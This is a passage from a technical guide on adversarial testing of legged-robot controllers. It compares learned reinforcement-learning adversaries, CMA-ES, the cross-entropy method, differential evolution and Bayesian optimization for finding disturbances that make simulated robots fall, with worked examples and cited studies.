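| Without torque | 720 | Yes |

The penalty for leaving the robot standing was essential, while the tilt, shaking and torque terms mainly shortened training. Removing either the torque term or both the tilt and shaking terms made training take about three times as long. The table gives one figure for each version, and training times can vary from run to run, so the difference between 650 and 720 may be due to chance.

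Giving the adversary the negative of the controller's reward failed because a fall ended the controller's penalties. Let $G$ be the total reward the controller would earn over the rest of the trial if it stayed up. A fall replaces $G$ with 0, so an adversary that receives $-G$ gains from a fall only if $G$ is positive. Walking controllers often lose reward for high torques, poor foot clearance and straying from the commanded speed. Once an attack makes the robot walk badly enough, $G$ turns negative, and the adversary does better by keeping the robot stumbling than by making it fall.

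The negated reward did produce falls in another study. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, corrupted the sensor readings of a simulated ANYmal that ran at about 3.7 m/s. The controller's reward was 0.3 points per m/s of forward speed, up to 4 m/s, minus a small penalty for torque. The average reward stayed positive even under attack, so a fall reduced the controller's total reward. The robot fell in 10 of 30 four-second trials under attack, compared with 1 of 30 under random errors of the same maximum size. A tester can check the sign of the average reward under random disturbances before deciding whether to negate it.

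Their adversary also needed access to the controller's internals, because it used the gradient of the controller's network to decide whether to raise or lower each sensor reading. It learned only how to divide the error among the readings. The best methods that used gradients alone caused 8 falls in 30 trials, too close to the learned version's 10 to show that learning led to more falls. The learned version did slow the robot more on flat ground, to an average of 2.2 m/s, compared with 2.9 m/s for the best of the other methods.

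The same group's *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related attack on another four-legged robot, the Aliengo. The attack raised the number of falls per 100 control steps from 0.46 to 1.42, compared with 1.23 for the strongest gradient method. Because the rate is per step, it doesn't show what share of trials ended in a fall.

### Choosing when to attack a humanoid

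Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Keep on Going* (2026), trained an adversary against the Unitree G1 that also decided when to act. At each step it set a switch $b_t$ to 1 to disturb the robot or 0 to leave it alone, and paid $\lambda$ for every step on which it acted:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big] - \lambda \sum_t b_t.$$

(This $\lambda$ is a price per attack and has nothing to do with the smoothness coefficient above.)

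An earlier version of the study, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), describes the adversary in more detail. Its reward $R_t$ combined a bonus for a fall with the squares of the trunk's tilt, its rolling and pitching speeds, and its vertical speed. The adversary could add errors to sensor readings and joint commands, distort the robot's map of the terrain, and change the strength of the joints. It also had access to quantities that the controller could not read, such as the robot's true velocity. The team also adopted Shi and colleagues' smoothness penalty.

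The adversary was penalized for each attack, so it attacked selectively. It did nothing while the robot crossed flat ground, but when the robot prepared to climb stairs, it made the robot fall by disturbing only a few steps. An engineer can use the timing of the attacks to find when the controller is weakest, which is difficult with an adversary that pushes all the time.

The team tested three types of controller under random disturbances and under the learned adversary, with the same limits on both:

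| Disturbances in the controller's training | Success under random disturbances | Success under the learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

A tester who saw 94.4% success might have approved the second controller, yet it failed every trial against an adversary under the same limits. The third controller's 95.7% is harder to interpret because that controller had trained against this kind of adversary. A new adversary trained against the finished controller would be a stricter test.

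Training against the adversary also helped on real robots. Across five terrains, with 50 crossings of each, the adversarially trained controller succeeded 90% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the controller trained with random disturbances. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports a similar benefit in a test without a learned adversary. The researchers applied constant forces to a two-legged robot in 5 N increments up to 30 N, and the adversarially trained controller withstood a wider range of them.

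### What training and retraining cost

In each training iteration, the algorithm simulates a batch of steps and updates the networks. The amount of simulation per iteration therefore depends on the batch size, which is the number of parallel robots times the steps each one takes. Long and colleagues used 4,096 robots and 100 steps, or 409,600 control steps per batch. To test four finished controllers, they trained a new adversary against each for 500 epochs. If an epoch is one batch, each adversary took about 205 million steps, equivalent to 410,000 rollouts of the running example. With batches of that size, Shi and colleagues' 240 iterations would take 98 million steps, or 197,000 rollouts, and their slowest version would need 590,000 rollouts. Smaller batches would reduce these figures in proportion.

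Random testing with 410,000 rollouts would have a 95% chance of finding any weakness that causes a fall at least once in 137,000 rollouts. If the tester wants just a single fall, training an adversary is worthwhile only when falls are rarer than that.

A reinforcement-learning adversary can learn to push the robot steadily to one side and then reverse the push at the right moment, because it receives a reward for each partial success. This sequence will almost never come up by chance if a tester draws a new sideways force between −20 and 20 N at every step. Those forces largely cancel, and their average over half a second is typically only about 2 N from zero. Random forces that stay constant for longer cancel less, so a tester should try those before training an adversary.

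An adversary also learns to exploit the weaknesses of only one controller. When engineers change the controller, they can test the new version against the old adversary in a few rollouts. If the robot falls, the weakness is still there, but if it stays up, the new controller may have other weaknesses that the old adversary never learned to exploit. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this by training an adversary that could push the simple controller to one side only, and then training the controller to withstand it. A new adversary that could push both ways toppled the improved controller by using pushes to the other side.

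The stronger controller did better after similar retraining, in which it had a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees instead of 3. Only training new adversaries could show which of the two controllers still had a weakness.

Long and colleagues trained the controller for 5,000 epochs and each new adversary for 500. The three controllers trained with simpler methods failed at the first attack, while the one trained with the team's full method withstood many. Training one adversary to test a finished controller is practical, but testing 20 successive versions this way would take about 4 billion steps, twice as many as training the controller once. Starting each new adversary from the previous one's weights might save time, but it would also steer the search towards weaknesses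 that the engineers may already have fixed. A tester who does this should still train an adversary from scratch before the robot's release.

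## How do CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method search for disturbances?

Training a reinforcement-learning adversary can take hundreds of thousands of rollouts, and the result is a program that reacts to the robot. A tester who fixes the disturbance before the trial has a simpler object to find: a list of numbers, such as the four that describe the push in version A. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, and the cross-entropy method both search for such lists with the same loop:

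1. Draw a batch of candidate disturbances from a probability distribution, usually a normal one.
2. Run a rollout with each candidate and compute its fall score.
3. Rank the candidates by score.
4. Move the distribution towards the best ones and draw the next batch.

Neither method needs gradients, and both can run all the rollouts in a batch at once. They differ in how they carry out the fourth step, which affects how many rollouts a batch needs and how easily the search stalls.

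### How CMA-ES moves its distribution

CMA-ES draws each candidate $x_k$ from a normal distribution with three parts:

$$x_k = m + \sigma y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C).$$

The mean $m$ is the centre of the search, the step size $\sigma$ sets its overall width, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets its shape. By default, a batch has $\lambda = 4 + \lfloor 3 \ln n \rfloor$ candidates, where $n$ is the length of the list. That gives 8 candidates for the four-number push and 24 for the 1,000 forces of version B. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, suggests starting at a random point with a step size of 0.3 times the allowed range. In version A the ranges are 300 N for the force and 0.2 seconds for the duration, so the tester should first rescale every number to run from 0 to 1.

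The new mean is a weighted average of the better half of the batch:

$$m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{\lambda/2} w_i\, x_{i:\lambda},$$

where $x_{i:\lambda}$ is the candidate with the $i$-th best score. With eight candidates, the default weights are about 0.53, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.04. If the four best pushes had forces of 280, 250, 260 and 200 N, the mean force would move to about 265 N. Only the ranking matters, so it makes no difference whether a fall scores 180 or 1,000. The tester is spared the balancing of reward terms that a reinforcement-learning adversary requires.

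The step size depends on whether the mean has been moving steadily or back and forth. CMA-ES keeps a running sum $p_\sigma$ of the mean's recent moves, in which older moves fade, and compares its length with the length expected if the rankings were random:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\!\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\lVert p_\sigma \rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathcal{N}(0, I)\rVert} - 1\right)\right).$$

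A long path means several moves went the same way, so fewer, larger steps would have covered the same distance. A short path means the moves cancelled out, which usually happens when the search is circling a good solution. With the default constants $c_\sigma$ and $d_\sigma$ for a search over four numbers, a path twice the expected length widens the search by a third, and a path half the expected length narrows it by 13%.

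The covariance matrix lets the search change several numbers together. Suppose the worst moment for a push comes slightly later the further forward the push comes from. Changing the direction alone would then lower the score, as would changing the start time alone, but changing both in step would keep it high. CMA-ES can pick up this pattern by adding successful steps to the matrix:

$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\, C + c_1\, p_c p_c^{\mathsf T} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\lambda/2} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}\, y_{i:\lambda}^{\mathsf T}.$$

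Each product $y y^{\mathsf T}$ stretches the distribution along the direction of a step that scored well. The vector $p_c$ is another running sum of moves, which captures directions that improve the score over several batches. This update is slightly simplified, since Hansen's default also gives negative weights to the worse half of the batch, which narrows the distribution along those steps.

### Limits, ties and repeated starts

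A normal distribution has no edges, but a disturbance budget does, and the most damaging push often lies right at the limit. Redrawing every candidate outside the budget works best when the solution is well inside it. The obvious alternative is to cut a 340 N push down to 300 N and carry on. Hansen advises against feeding such repaired candidates straight into the updates, because the step size may then grow without limit or shrink too fast. A safer way is to simulate the repaired push $\bar x$ but subtract a penalty from the original candidate's score:

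$$J(f(\bar x)) - \alpha \lVert x - \bar x \rVert^2.$$

Tied scores are a bigger problem. With a yes-or-no score, all eight candidates in the first batch would probably score 0. Hansen treats a run of equal scores as a reason to stop and rethink how candidates are scored. Scoring by trunk tilt avoids these ties, at least until every candidate makes the robot fall.

Noise can also distort the ranking of pushes. If the robot's starting pose varies between trials, a mediocre push may rank first because of one lucky rollout. The step-size rule also works poorly when scores are very noisy. Larger batches make the search more robust and less likely to settle on a local optimum, but each update then needs more rollouts. Hansen recommends running several independent searches with increasing batch sizes.

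Testing only eight candidates at a time would leave most of a modern simulator idle. A simulator that runs 4,096 robots in parallel could run 512 separate searches of version A at once, each from a different starting push. This may use the hardware better than one very large batch, because separate searches can find different falls.

### Why 1,000 numbers are too many for the full matrix

The covariance matrix has $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries, which is 10 for version A and 500,500 for version B with every force fixed in advance. A batch of 24 rollouts provides very little information about half a million entries, so CMA-ES has to change the matrix slowly, with rates $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ roughly proportional to $1/n^2$. Much larger rates would let chance patterns in a few batches confine the search to a handful of directions.

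The speed of learning follows from the update. After about $1/(c_1 + c_\mu)$ batches, the weight of the starting matrix has fallen to 37%. With the default rates, this takes the following numbers of rollouts:

| Numbers in the disturbance | Candidates per batch | Distinct entries in the matrix | Rollouts until the starting matrix has 37% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (version A) | 8 | 10 | 70 |
| 20 (version B, forces held for a second) | 12 | 210 | 960 |
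| 1,000 (version B, every step) | 24 | 500,500 | 2 million |

Two million rollouts is more than Ovinnikov and colleagues used to train a controller. The algorithm's own calculations also take longer when each candidate contains more numbers, but this is a smaller problem than the rollouts. By Hansen's timing formula for an old 2.5 GHz desktop processor, these calculations take microseconds per candidate with four numbers and about 0.03 seconds with 1,000, which adds up to about 16 hours over 2 million rollouts.

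The search can still make progress before it has learned the matrix, because the mean and the step size adapt much faster. The running sum $p_c$ also lets it find a single dominant direction in a number of rollouts proportional to $n$ rather than $n^2$. But the early candidates in version B would be poor, because their forces would largely cancel, like the random forces discussed earlier, and many would break the limit on how fast the force can change. Holding each force for a second, or interpolating between 20 values, removes both problems.

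Another option is to learn only the 1,000 variances and treat the numbers as independent. This takes much less computation, but the search can no longer account for a push at one step working best with a push at the next.

### The cross-entropy method and rare events

The cross-entropy method began as a way to estimate the probabilities of rare events, such as failures in communication networks. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) traces it to an algorithm that Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997. Rubinstein soon found that a small change turned the algorithm into a general optimizer.

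For a robot, the ideal distribution to sample from would be the tester's own distribution of disturbances, $p(x)$, restricted to those that cause falls:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{the robot falls under } x\}\; p(x)}{P_{\text{fall}}}.$$

Every rollout would then be a fall. The tester can't build this distribution because it depends on $P_{\text{fall}}$, which is unknown. The method instead chooses the closest member of a simple family, such as the normal distributions. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and minimizing this is equivalent here to minimizing the cross-entropy that gives the method its name. To fit a normal distribution, the method simply computes the mean and variance of the disturbances that caused falls in the batch, weighted as described below.

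If falls are rare, the first batch contains none and there is nothing to average. The method therefore works towards falls in stages. In each round it sets a threshold $\gamma_t$ at the score that only the top share $\rho$ of candidates reach, typically between 1% and 10%. These candidates are the elite $E_t$, and the next distribution takes its mean from them:

$$m_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_{i \in E_t} W_i\, x_i}{\sum_{i \in E_t} W_i}, \qquad W_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q_t(x_i)}.$$

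Here $q_t$ is the distribution that produced the batch. The weights $W_i$ direct the search toward the high-scoring disturbances that are most likely under $p$. When the tester only wants a high score and has no particular $p$, the search omits the weights and counts every elite candidate equally.

De Boer and colleagues demonstrated the staged version on a small network with five random path lengths. They estimated the probability that the shortest route was longer than 2, which is about 1.3 in 100,000. Five rounds of 1,000 samples raised the threshold from 0.58 to 2. A final 100,000 samples then gave an estimate with a relative error of 3%. Random sampling needed 100 million samples for the same accuracy.

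### An idealized search for a 1-in-10,000 fall

Suppose a random push topples the robot once in 10,000 rollouts. The tester runs 200 rollouts per round and keeps the top 10%, or 20 pushes, as the elite. In the ideal case, each new distribution is the original one restricted to the region of the previous elite, and each round makes falls ten times as common.

| Round | Region sampled | Chance that one push causes a fall | Expected falls in 200 rollouts |
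|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All pushes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Top 10% by score | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Top 1% | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 4 | Top 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 20 |

By the fourth round, after 800 rollouts, every elite sample is a fall, and the first fall probably appeared a round earlier. Random testing needs about 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of finding at least one fall.

Real searches will fall short of this because it rests on three assumptions. The first is that a normal distribution can match the elite region, which it can't do exactly, but the loss may be modest. If the score depends on a single normally distributed number, the weighted method with large batches still produces falls in about 6% of the rollouts in the fourth round, or 12 out of 200.

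A second assumption is that 20 pushes are enough to fit the next distribution. That may be true for version A, which has four means and four variances, but not for a distribution with 1,000 of each.

The third assumption, that high scores lead towards falls, is the most important. For example, a robot might be vulnerable only to pushes from a narrow arc on the left at a particular moment in the stride, while strong pushes from the front tilt it by 35 degrees without toppling it. The frontal pushes would fill the elite, and the search would move away from the weakness. If the score records only whether the robot fell, all disturbances that don't cause a fall score the same, so the search can't tell which are closer to causing one. This is why Uesato and colleagues expected the method to need well over 300,000 episodes on their standing humanoid.

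The unweighted version can also stall on an easy slope because it computes the variance around the elite's own mean, which narrows the distribution in the direction of progress. Hansen identifies this as a cause of premature convergence, especially with small batches. CMA-ES avoids it by measuring steps from the old mean.

If the score rises steadily with one number and the elite is the top 10% of samples, the standard deviation shrinks to 41% of its previous value every round. Measured in starting standard deviations, the mean moves by 1.76 in the first round, 0.72 in the second and 0.30 in the third, and its total movement never exceeds about 3.0. A 1-in-10,000 fall lies 3.7 standard deviations out, so the search would stop at pushes about as rare as 1 in 700. Setting a minimum standard deviation or starting with a wider distribution prevents this.

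### Turning a biased search into a fall rate

When a search favours disturbances that cause falls, its raw fall count is misleading, and importance weights correct it. Suppose that 10% of the pushes a robot will meet come from the left. The search has found that the robot falls more easily when pushed from that side, so it draws half of its 1,000 pushes from there. Of the 500 pushes from the left, 100 cause a fall, compared with one of the other 500.

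The raw fall rate is 10.1%. But a push from the left was five times as common in the test as it should be, so each of those falls gets a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The other fall gets $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. The corrected estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 1.8}{1{,}000} = 2.18\%.$$

The single fall with the large weight counts as much as nine falls from the left. Without it, the estimate would have been 2.0%. Estimates become unstable when a few rare falls account for much of the total weight, which is more likely the further the search distribution moves from the original one.

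The best distribution for estimating a fall rate is also broader than the best one for finding a fall, which excludes pushes that rarely topple the robot. When the same push may or may not cause a fall, Uesato and colleagues show that the tester should sample it in proportion to its original probability times the square root of its chance of causing one. Compared with random testing, a push that topples the robot 1% of the time then gets a tenth of the boost given to one that always does, rather than the hundredth it would get if the tester used the chance itself.

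Long lists make weights much less reliable. For a disturbance of 1,000 independent numbers, the weight is a product of 1,000 ratios. If every ratio is 1.01, the weight is about 21,000, and if every ratio is 0.99, it is 0.00004. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) tested the staged method by estimating the probability of an extremely unlikely sum of only 80 random numbers, each 0 or 1. A typical estimate was 3 × 10<sup>−28</sup>, with an estimated relative error of 30%. The true probability was 8.1 × 10<sup>−28</sup>, so the estimate was 63% too low, well outside its estimated error. Larger batches helped, but the method became less reliable as the list grew longer.

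### How a narrowing search loses a failure mode

For example, a controller might fall when pushed from the left (−90 degrees) or the right (+90 degrees), and be slightly weaker against pushes from the left. In the first round of 200 pushes, the elite might then contain 13 from the left and 7 from the right.

The cross-entropy method fits one normal distribution to all 20 elite pushes. Its mean is −27 degrees, close to the front, where the robot may be stable. Its standard deviation is 86 degrees, so it still covers both sides, but a push from the left is now 1.9 times as likely to be drawn as one from the right. Pushes from the left also keep their advantage in score. If both effects continue, the expected number of elite pushes from the right falls from 7 to 4, then 2, then 0. After four rounds, the search would almost have stopped testing the right side, even though the robot is still vulnerable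 there.

The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution can stop sampling one of two failure modes, and so can CMA-ES, which also uses a single normal distribution. This doesn't matter to a tester who needs only one fall, but a tester who wants a list of weaknesses will miss one of the two, and one who wants a fall rate may get an estimate that is far too low. Importance weights can't correct for falls that the search never samples. The estimate may even look more stable as the second failure mode disappears, because the search no longer samples the rare pushes with large weights.

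One remedy is to use a mixture of distributions, which could keep one component on each side. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes this version of the cross-entropy method. A simpler precaution is to draw 10% of every batch from the original distribution. Since $q$ is then never less than a tenth of $p$, no weight can exceed 10, and the right side keeps receiving some pushes. Other options are to run separate searches from different starting points or to use a method that keeps an archive of varied solutions.

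### Differential evolution on simulated legged robots

The most relevant comparison on legged robots used a third algorithm, differential evolution. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto compared it with random search and finite differences on two standard simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Humanoid. The disturbance was a fixed error in the strength of each joint, for example 20% too much torque at one hip throughout the walk. The algorithms therefore searched for one number per joint, 8 for Ant and 17 for Humanoid.

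Differential evolution keeps a population of candidates instead of a formula for a distribution. To make a new candidate, it adds the difference between two random members to the best one so far:

$$v = \delta_{\text{best}} + F\,(\delta_{r_1} - \delta_{r_2}),$$

with $F$ drawn between 0.5 and 1. It then mixes about 70% of the numbers in $v$ with the remaining ones from an existing member, and replaces that member if the new candidate scores at least as well. The differences shrink as the population draws together, so the steps get smaller without a separate rule for step size.

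The team gave all three methods the same computing time, 1,250 minutes on Ant and 2,250 on Humanoid. On Ant, differential evolution found the errors that reduced the walking reward most and converged fastest. On Humanoid, it did no better than random search, and neither found errors that made much difference. The team plotted only one curve for each method, so it is hard to judge how much of differential evolution's advantage on Ant was due to chance.

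Noise may have hurt the performance of finite differences. This method estimates a slope by changing one joint's error slightly, rerunning the trial and subtracting the two rewards. Random variation between trials can easily be larger than the difference in reward caused by such a small change. Differential evolution compares candidates that are further apart, which may make it less sensitive to this noise.

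On Ant, with errors limited to 50%, the strongest attack it found raised the torques in three legs by 33–49% and left the fourth leg almost unchanged, which unbalanced the gait. Most of the 120 candidates in the final population had large errors at the hip and ankle of the robot's main driving leg. An engineer can learn more from this agreement than from the single best candidate.

The search took many rollouts because the team averaged 100 for each candidate. One generation took 12,000 rollouts on Ant, with 120 candidates, and 25,500 on Humanoid, with 255. These figures double if the program also reran the existing members for every comparison, as the published pseudocode implies. A CMA-ES batch for eight numbers has 10 candidates by default, so it would take 1,000 rollouts with the same averaging. The experiment did not include CMA-ES, so it does not show whether CMA-ES would find an equally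 strong attack with fewer rollouts in total. It also scored attacks by the walking reward, so an attack could count as a success by slowing the robot without making it fall.

Humanoid resists torque errors but is vulnerable to small changes in its body shape. *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots* (Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022), from the same group, used differential evolution to change the lengths or thicknesses of body parts. Changes of 1% reduced Humanoid's reward significantly, and changes of 10% reduced it almost to zero. In one attack, the search made the head thicker and most other parts thinner, which left the robot top-heavy. The controllers in the two studies had different rewards in training, so part of the contrast may come from the controllers.

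This search ran for 100 generations and averaged 50 rollouts per candidate. With 38 candidates per generation, each search on Humanoid took 190,000 rollouts, about as many as training an adversary for 240 iterations by the earlier estimate. Much of that total comes from the averaging, so a tester could first score each candidate with five rollouts and average more rollouts only for the best few. The winners then need fresh rollouts, because the best score among thousands of noisy averages is partly due to luck. Both teams reran their final attacks with 1,000 new simulations or averages.

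### Recent uses on robots

Direct tests of CMA-ES or cross-entropy search against a legged controller are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Recent studies have used learned adversaries, such as the one Zhang and colleagues trained against the Unitree G1, or fixed sets of pushes, such as those of Lee and colleagues. Researchers have used both methods to test other systems. Corso and colleagues cite work that used the cross-entropy method to estimate failure rates for aircraft collision avoidance. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes how CMA-ES can distort the simulated shapes of objects so that robots trained to handle them fail. Each trial gives only success or failure, but CMA-ES can rank distortions by the share of attacks that succeed over many trials.

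The closest work on a legged robot searched for new skills instead of falls. In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) used the cross-entropy method to make a finished G1 controller perform tasks it had never been trained on, such as lifting a shutter and walking under it. They left the controller unchanged and searched only over its inputs. At each decision, they tested 1,024 candidates for 40 control steps from a saved state, then applied the best one for 20 steps before searching again. They set a minimum standard deviation to keep the search from narrowing too far.

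The search's success depended heavily on which numbers it varied. The controller takes a command of 256 numbers, and searching over them directly never completed the shutter task in ten attempts. Searching over changes to the 29 joint targets, and converting each change into a command, succeeded in 7 of 10. Searching along 29 random directions in the command space failed every time, so searching over fewer numbers was not enough. Similarly, a search for pushes could work better with 20 numbers that describe forces timed relative to the robot's stride than with 20 that describe forces at fixed times.

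A tester could adapt the scheme to version B by searching for the worst constant force over the next 0.8 seconds, applying it for 0.4 seconds and repeating. With 200 candidates per decision, a ten-second walk would take 25 decisions and 200,000 control steps, equivalent to 400 full rollouts. Each decision would involve two numbers instead of 1,000. Because it would look only 0.8 seconds ahead, the search would miss attacks that take several seconds to prepare, like the one in which Shi and colleagues' adversary first steered the robot to the edge of the stairs.

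## When is Bayesian optimization worth its overhead?

CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method use each batch of rollouts to update a distribution and then discard the individual results. Bayesian optimization keeps every result and fits its statistical model to all of them. This can reduce a search to tens or hundreds of rollouts, but choosing each disturbance to test takes more computation, and the model can lead to poor choices if its assumptions about the scores are wrong.

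### How the model chooses the next push

The search repeats a short loop:

1. Run a few random disturbances and record their fall scores.
2. Fit a model that predicts the score of any disturbance and the uncertainty of that prediction.
3. Use a formula called an acquisition function to pick the disturbance most worth trying.
4. Run it, add the score to the data and return to step 2.

The usual model is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of any set of disturbances as jointly normal. A kernel function determines how strongly two scores are correlated. A common choice is

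$$k(x, x') = s_0^2 \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big).$$

Here $s_0$ is the standard deviation of the scores before any data, and the length scale $\ell_i$ is roughly how far the $i$-th number must change before the score becomes hard to predict from the old one. After $n$ rollouts with scores $y$, the model's mean and variance for a new disturbance $x$ are

$$m_n(x) = m_0 + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\mathsf T}(K + \nu^2 I)^{-1}(y - m_0),$$

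$$s_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\mathsf T}(K + \nu^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

The matrix $K$ contains the covariances between past disturbances, the vector $\mathbf{k}(x)$ contains those between $x$ and each past one, $m_0$ is the score expected before any data, and $\nu^2$ is the variance of the noise. One widely used acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, picks

$$x_{n+1} = \arg\max_x \; m_n(x) + \kappa\, s_n(x).$$

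A larger $\kappa$ favours disturbances with uncertain scores over those with high predicted scores.

For example, a tester might fix the start time and duration of the push in version A and search only over its force and direction. Before any rollouts, the model expects a tilt of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 20. The length scales are 100 N and 60 degrees, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Three rollouts give tilts of 10 degrees for 150 N from the front, 25 degrees for 150 N from the left, and 18 degrees for 250 N from the front. The formulas then give the following values for three candidates:

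| Candidate | Predicted tilt | Standard deviation | Bound with κ = 1 | Bound with κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 N from the left | 24° | 15° | 39° | 54° |
| 250 N from the right | 19° | 19° | 38° | 57° |
| 200 N from the front | 13° | 4° | 17° | 21° |

With $\kappa = 1$, the tester runs the push from the left, where the robot has tilted most so far, but with $\kappa = 2$, the tester runs the push from the right, where there are no data yet. If that push tilts the robot by 45 degrees, the predicted tilt for a 300 N push from the right rises from 20 to 43 degrees after refitting, and its standard deviation falls from 19 to 9 degrees.

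### Modelling each part of a safety rule

A definition of a fall often combines several conditions, such as Lee and colleagues' limits on height and lean. A tester can turn each condition into a safety margin that becomes negative when the robot violates that condition, and use the smallest margin as the overall measure. Each margin may change smoothly with the push, but the overall measure has a kink wherever a different margin becomes the smallest. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel fits these kinks badly.

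*Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* fits a separate Gaussian process to each margin. For every candidate, the search computes a pessimistic estimate of each margin, $m_n - \kappa s_n$, and combines these estimates using the same minimum and maximum operations as the safety rule. It then runs the candidate with the lowest result.

The team first tried this on the larger of two shifted sine and cosine curves. With separate models, the search settled on the minimum in about 5 iterations in all 15 attempts. With a single model of the combined function, it took more than 35 iterations, and in 5 of the 15 attempts it never reached the minimum.

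The team then tested three simple simulated systems, none of them a legged robot, and repeated each experiment ten times:

| System | Numbers searched | Trials per search | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car braking for an obstacle | 100 sensor readings | 250 | More failures than random testing |
| Reacher, an arm moving to a target | 6 | 200 | More failures than with one model; random testing found none in 3 of 10 repeats |
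| Mountain Car, a car climbing out of a valley | 5 | 200 | Far more failures than with one model or random testing |

On one of the two Mountain Car controllers, the search with a single model found fewer failures than random testing, so using a badly fitting model can be worse than using none.

The study also shows that if the combined pessimistic estimate stays above zero for every allowed disturbance, the controller is safe with a probability that the tester chooses in advance. Unlike most black-box searches, this one can support such a conclusion because it assumes that each margin is smooth in the sense set by the kernel, with a known limit on how sharply it varies. Rollouts alone can't confirm that assumption, and falls give good reason to doubt it.

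### Why falls are hard to model

Near the limit of what a robot can withstand, a slightly harder push can turn a recovery into a fall. The running example's score exaggerates this jump by giving every fall 180 points. This doesn't hurt CMA-ES, which uses only the ranking, but a Gaussian process uses the values themselves. Suppose a 230 N push tilts the robot by 40 degrees and a 250 N push from the same direction topples it. With the settings used above and no other data, the model predicts a score of 330 for 300 N and −107 for 190 N, both of which are impossible. Shortening the length scale would make the predictions more sensible, but each rollout would then inform predictions for only a small range of pushes.

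A better approach is to model falls and near misses separately. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) designed a Gaussian process that combines yes-or-no outcomes with measurements available only when the robot succeeds. They used it to improve the controller of a real jumping quadruped, but a tester could use the same kind of model to locate the boundary between recovery and falling.

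Noise is also a problem near that boundary. If a push topples the robot half the time and otherwise tilts it by 40 degrees, its scores have a standard deviation of 70, and none of them is close to the average. Averaging 64 rollouts reduces the standard deviation to about 9. It also makes the score change less abruptly at the boundary, because the share of falls usually changes gradually with force even though each rollout ends in either a fall or a recovery.

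The model is less informative when each disturbance is described by more numbers. Suppose every number runs from 0 to 1 and has a length scale of 0.3. The correlation between the scores of two random disturbances a typical distance apart is about 0.02 with the 4 numbers in version A and about 10⁻⁸ with 20 numbers. With 1,000 numbers it is effectively zero, so a rollout gives almost no information about other random candidates.

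Longer length scales restore the correlation, but using them assumes that no single number matters much. That assumption may explain the good result with 100 sensor readings, since the car's controller reacted in proportion to each reading and each had only a small effect. It is less plausible for forces timed to a robot's footfalls. *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots* (2018) states that ordinary Bayesian optimization already loses efficiency with the number of settings common in walking controllers. Its solution was to compare settings by how the robot behaves with them in simulation. A tester could similarly treat two pushes as similar if they cause similar simulated stumbles.

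Smoothness can also make the search pass over narrow weaknesses, including some that exist only because of simulator errors.

The computation also grows quickly. Fitting the model exactly to $n$ rollouts takes time proportional to $n^3$ and memory proportional to $n^2$. This is negligible with 200 rollouts, but with 10,000, each full refit takes 125,000 times as long and the $n \times n$ matrix alone takes up 0.8 GB. Adding one result to an existing fit takes time proportional to only $n^2$, but relearning the length scales requires full refits.

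### What batches and local models recover

Choosing one rollout at a time wastes a simulator that can run 4,096 robots at once. If a single rollout takes about as long as a full batch, 200 rollouts run one after another take as long as 819,200 run in full batches. That many random rollouts have a 95% chance of exposing any given weakness that causes a fall at least once in 273,000 rollouts on average. In the same time, the 512 parallel CMA-ES searches suggested earlier could each run 200 batches.

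Batch methods choose many disturbances before seeing any of their results. One method uses the fact that the formula for $s_n^2$ doesn't contain the scores, so the program can pick a push, calculate how much its result will reduce the uncertainty nearby, and pick the next push accordingly. Another method, Thompson sampling, draws a random function from the model for each place in the batch and picks that function's highest point. Both methods spread out the batch, but they choose each push without the results of the others, so 200 pushes in one batch usually provide less information than 200 in sequence.

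In version A, a batch of 4,096 rollouts can test every combination of eight values for each of the four numbers, which leaves much less for a model to predict. The model might be better used to choose 64 pushes, each run from 64 different starting poses, which would also deal with the noise.

Local models help with larger searches. A method called TuRBO fits a Gaussian process inside a small region around the best disturbance so far. It enlarges the region after a run of improvements and shrinks it after a run without any. It can also search several regions at once, and each may lead to a different fall. Because TuRBO no longer models the whole space, it is more like CMA-ES and can't support a claim that no fall exists.

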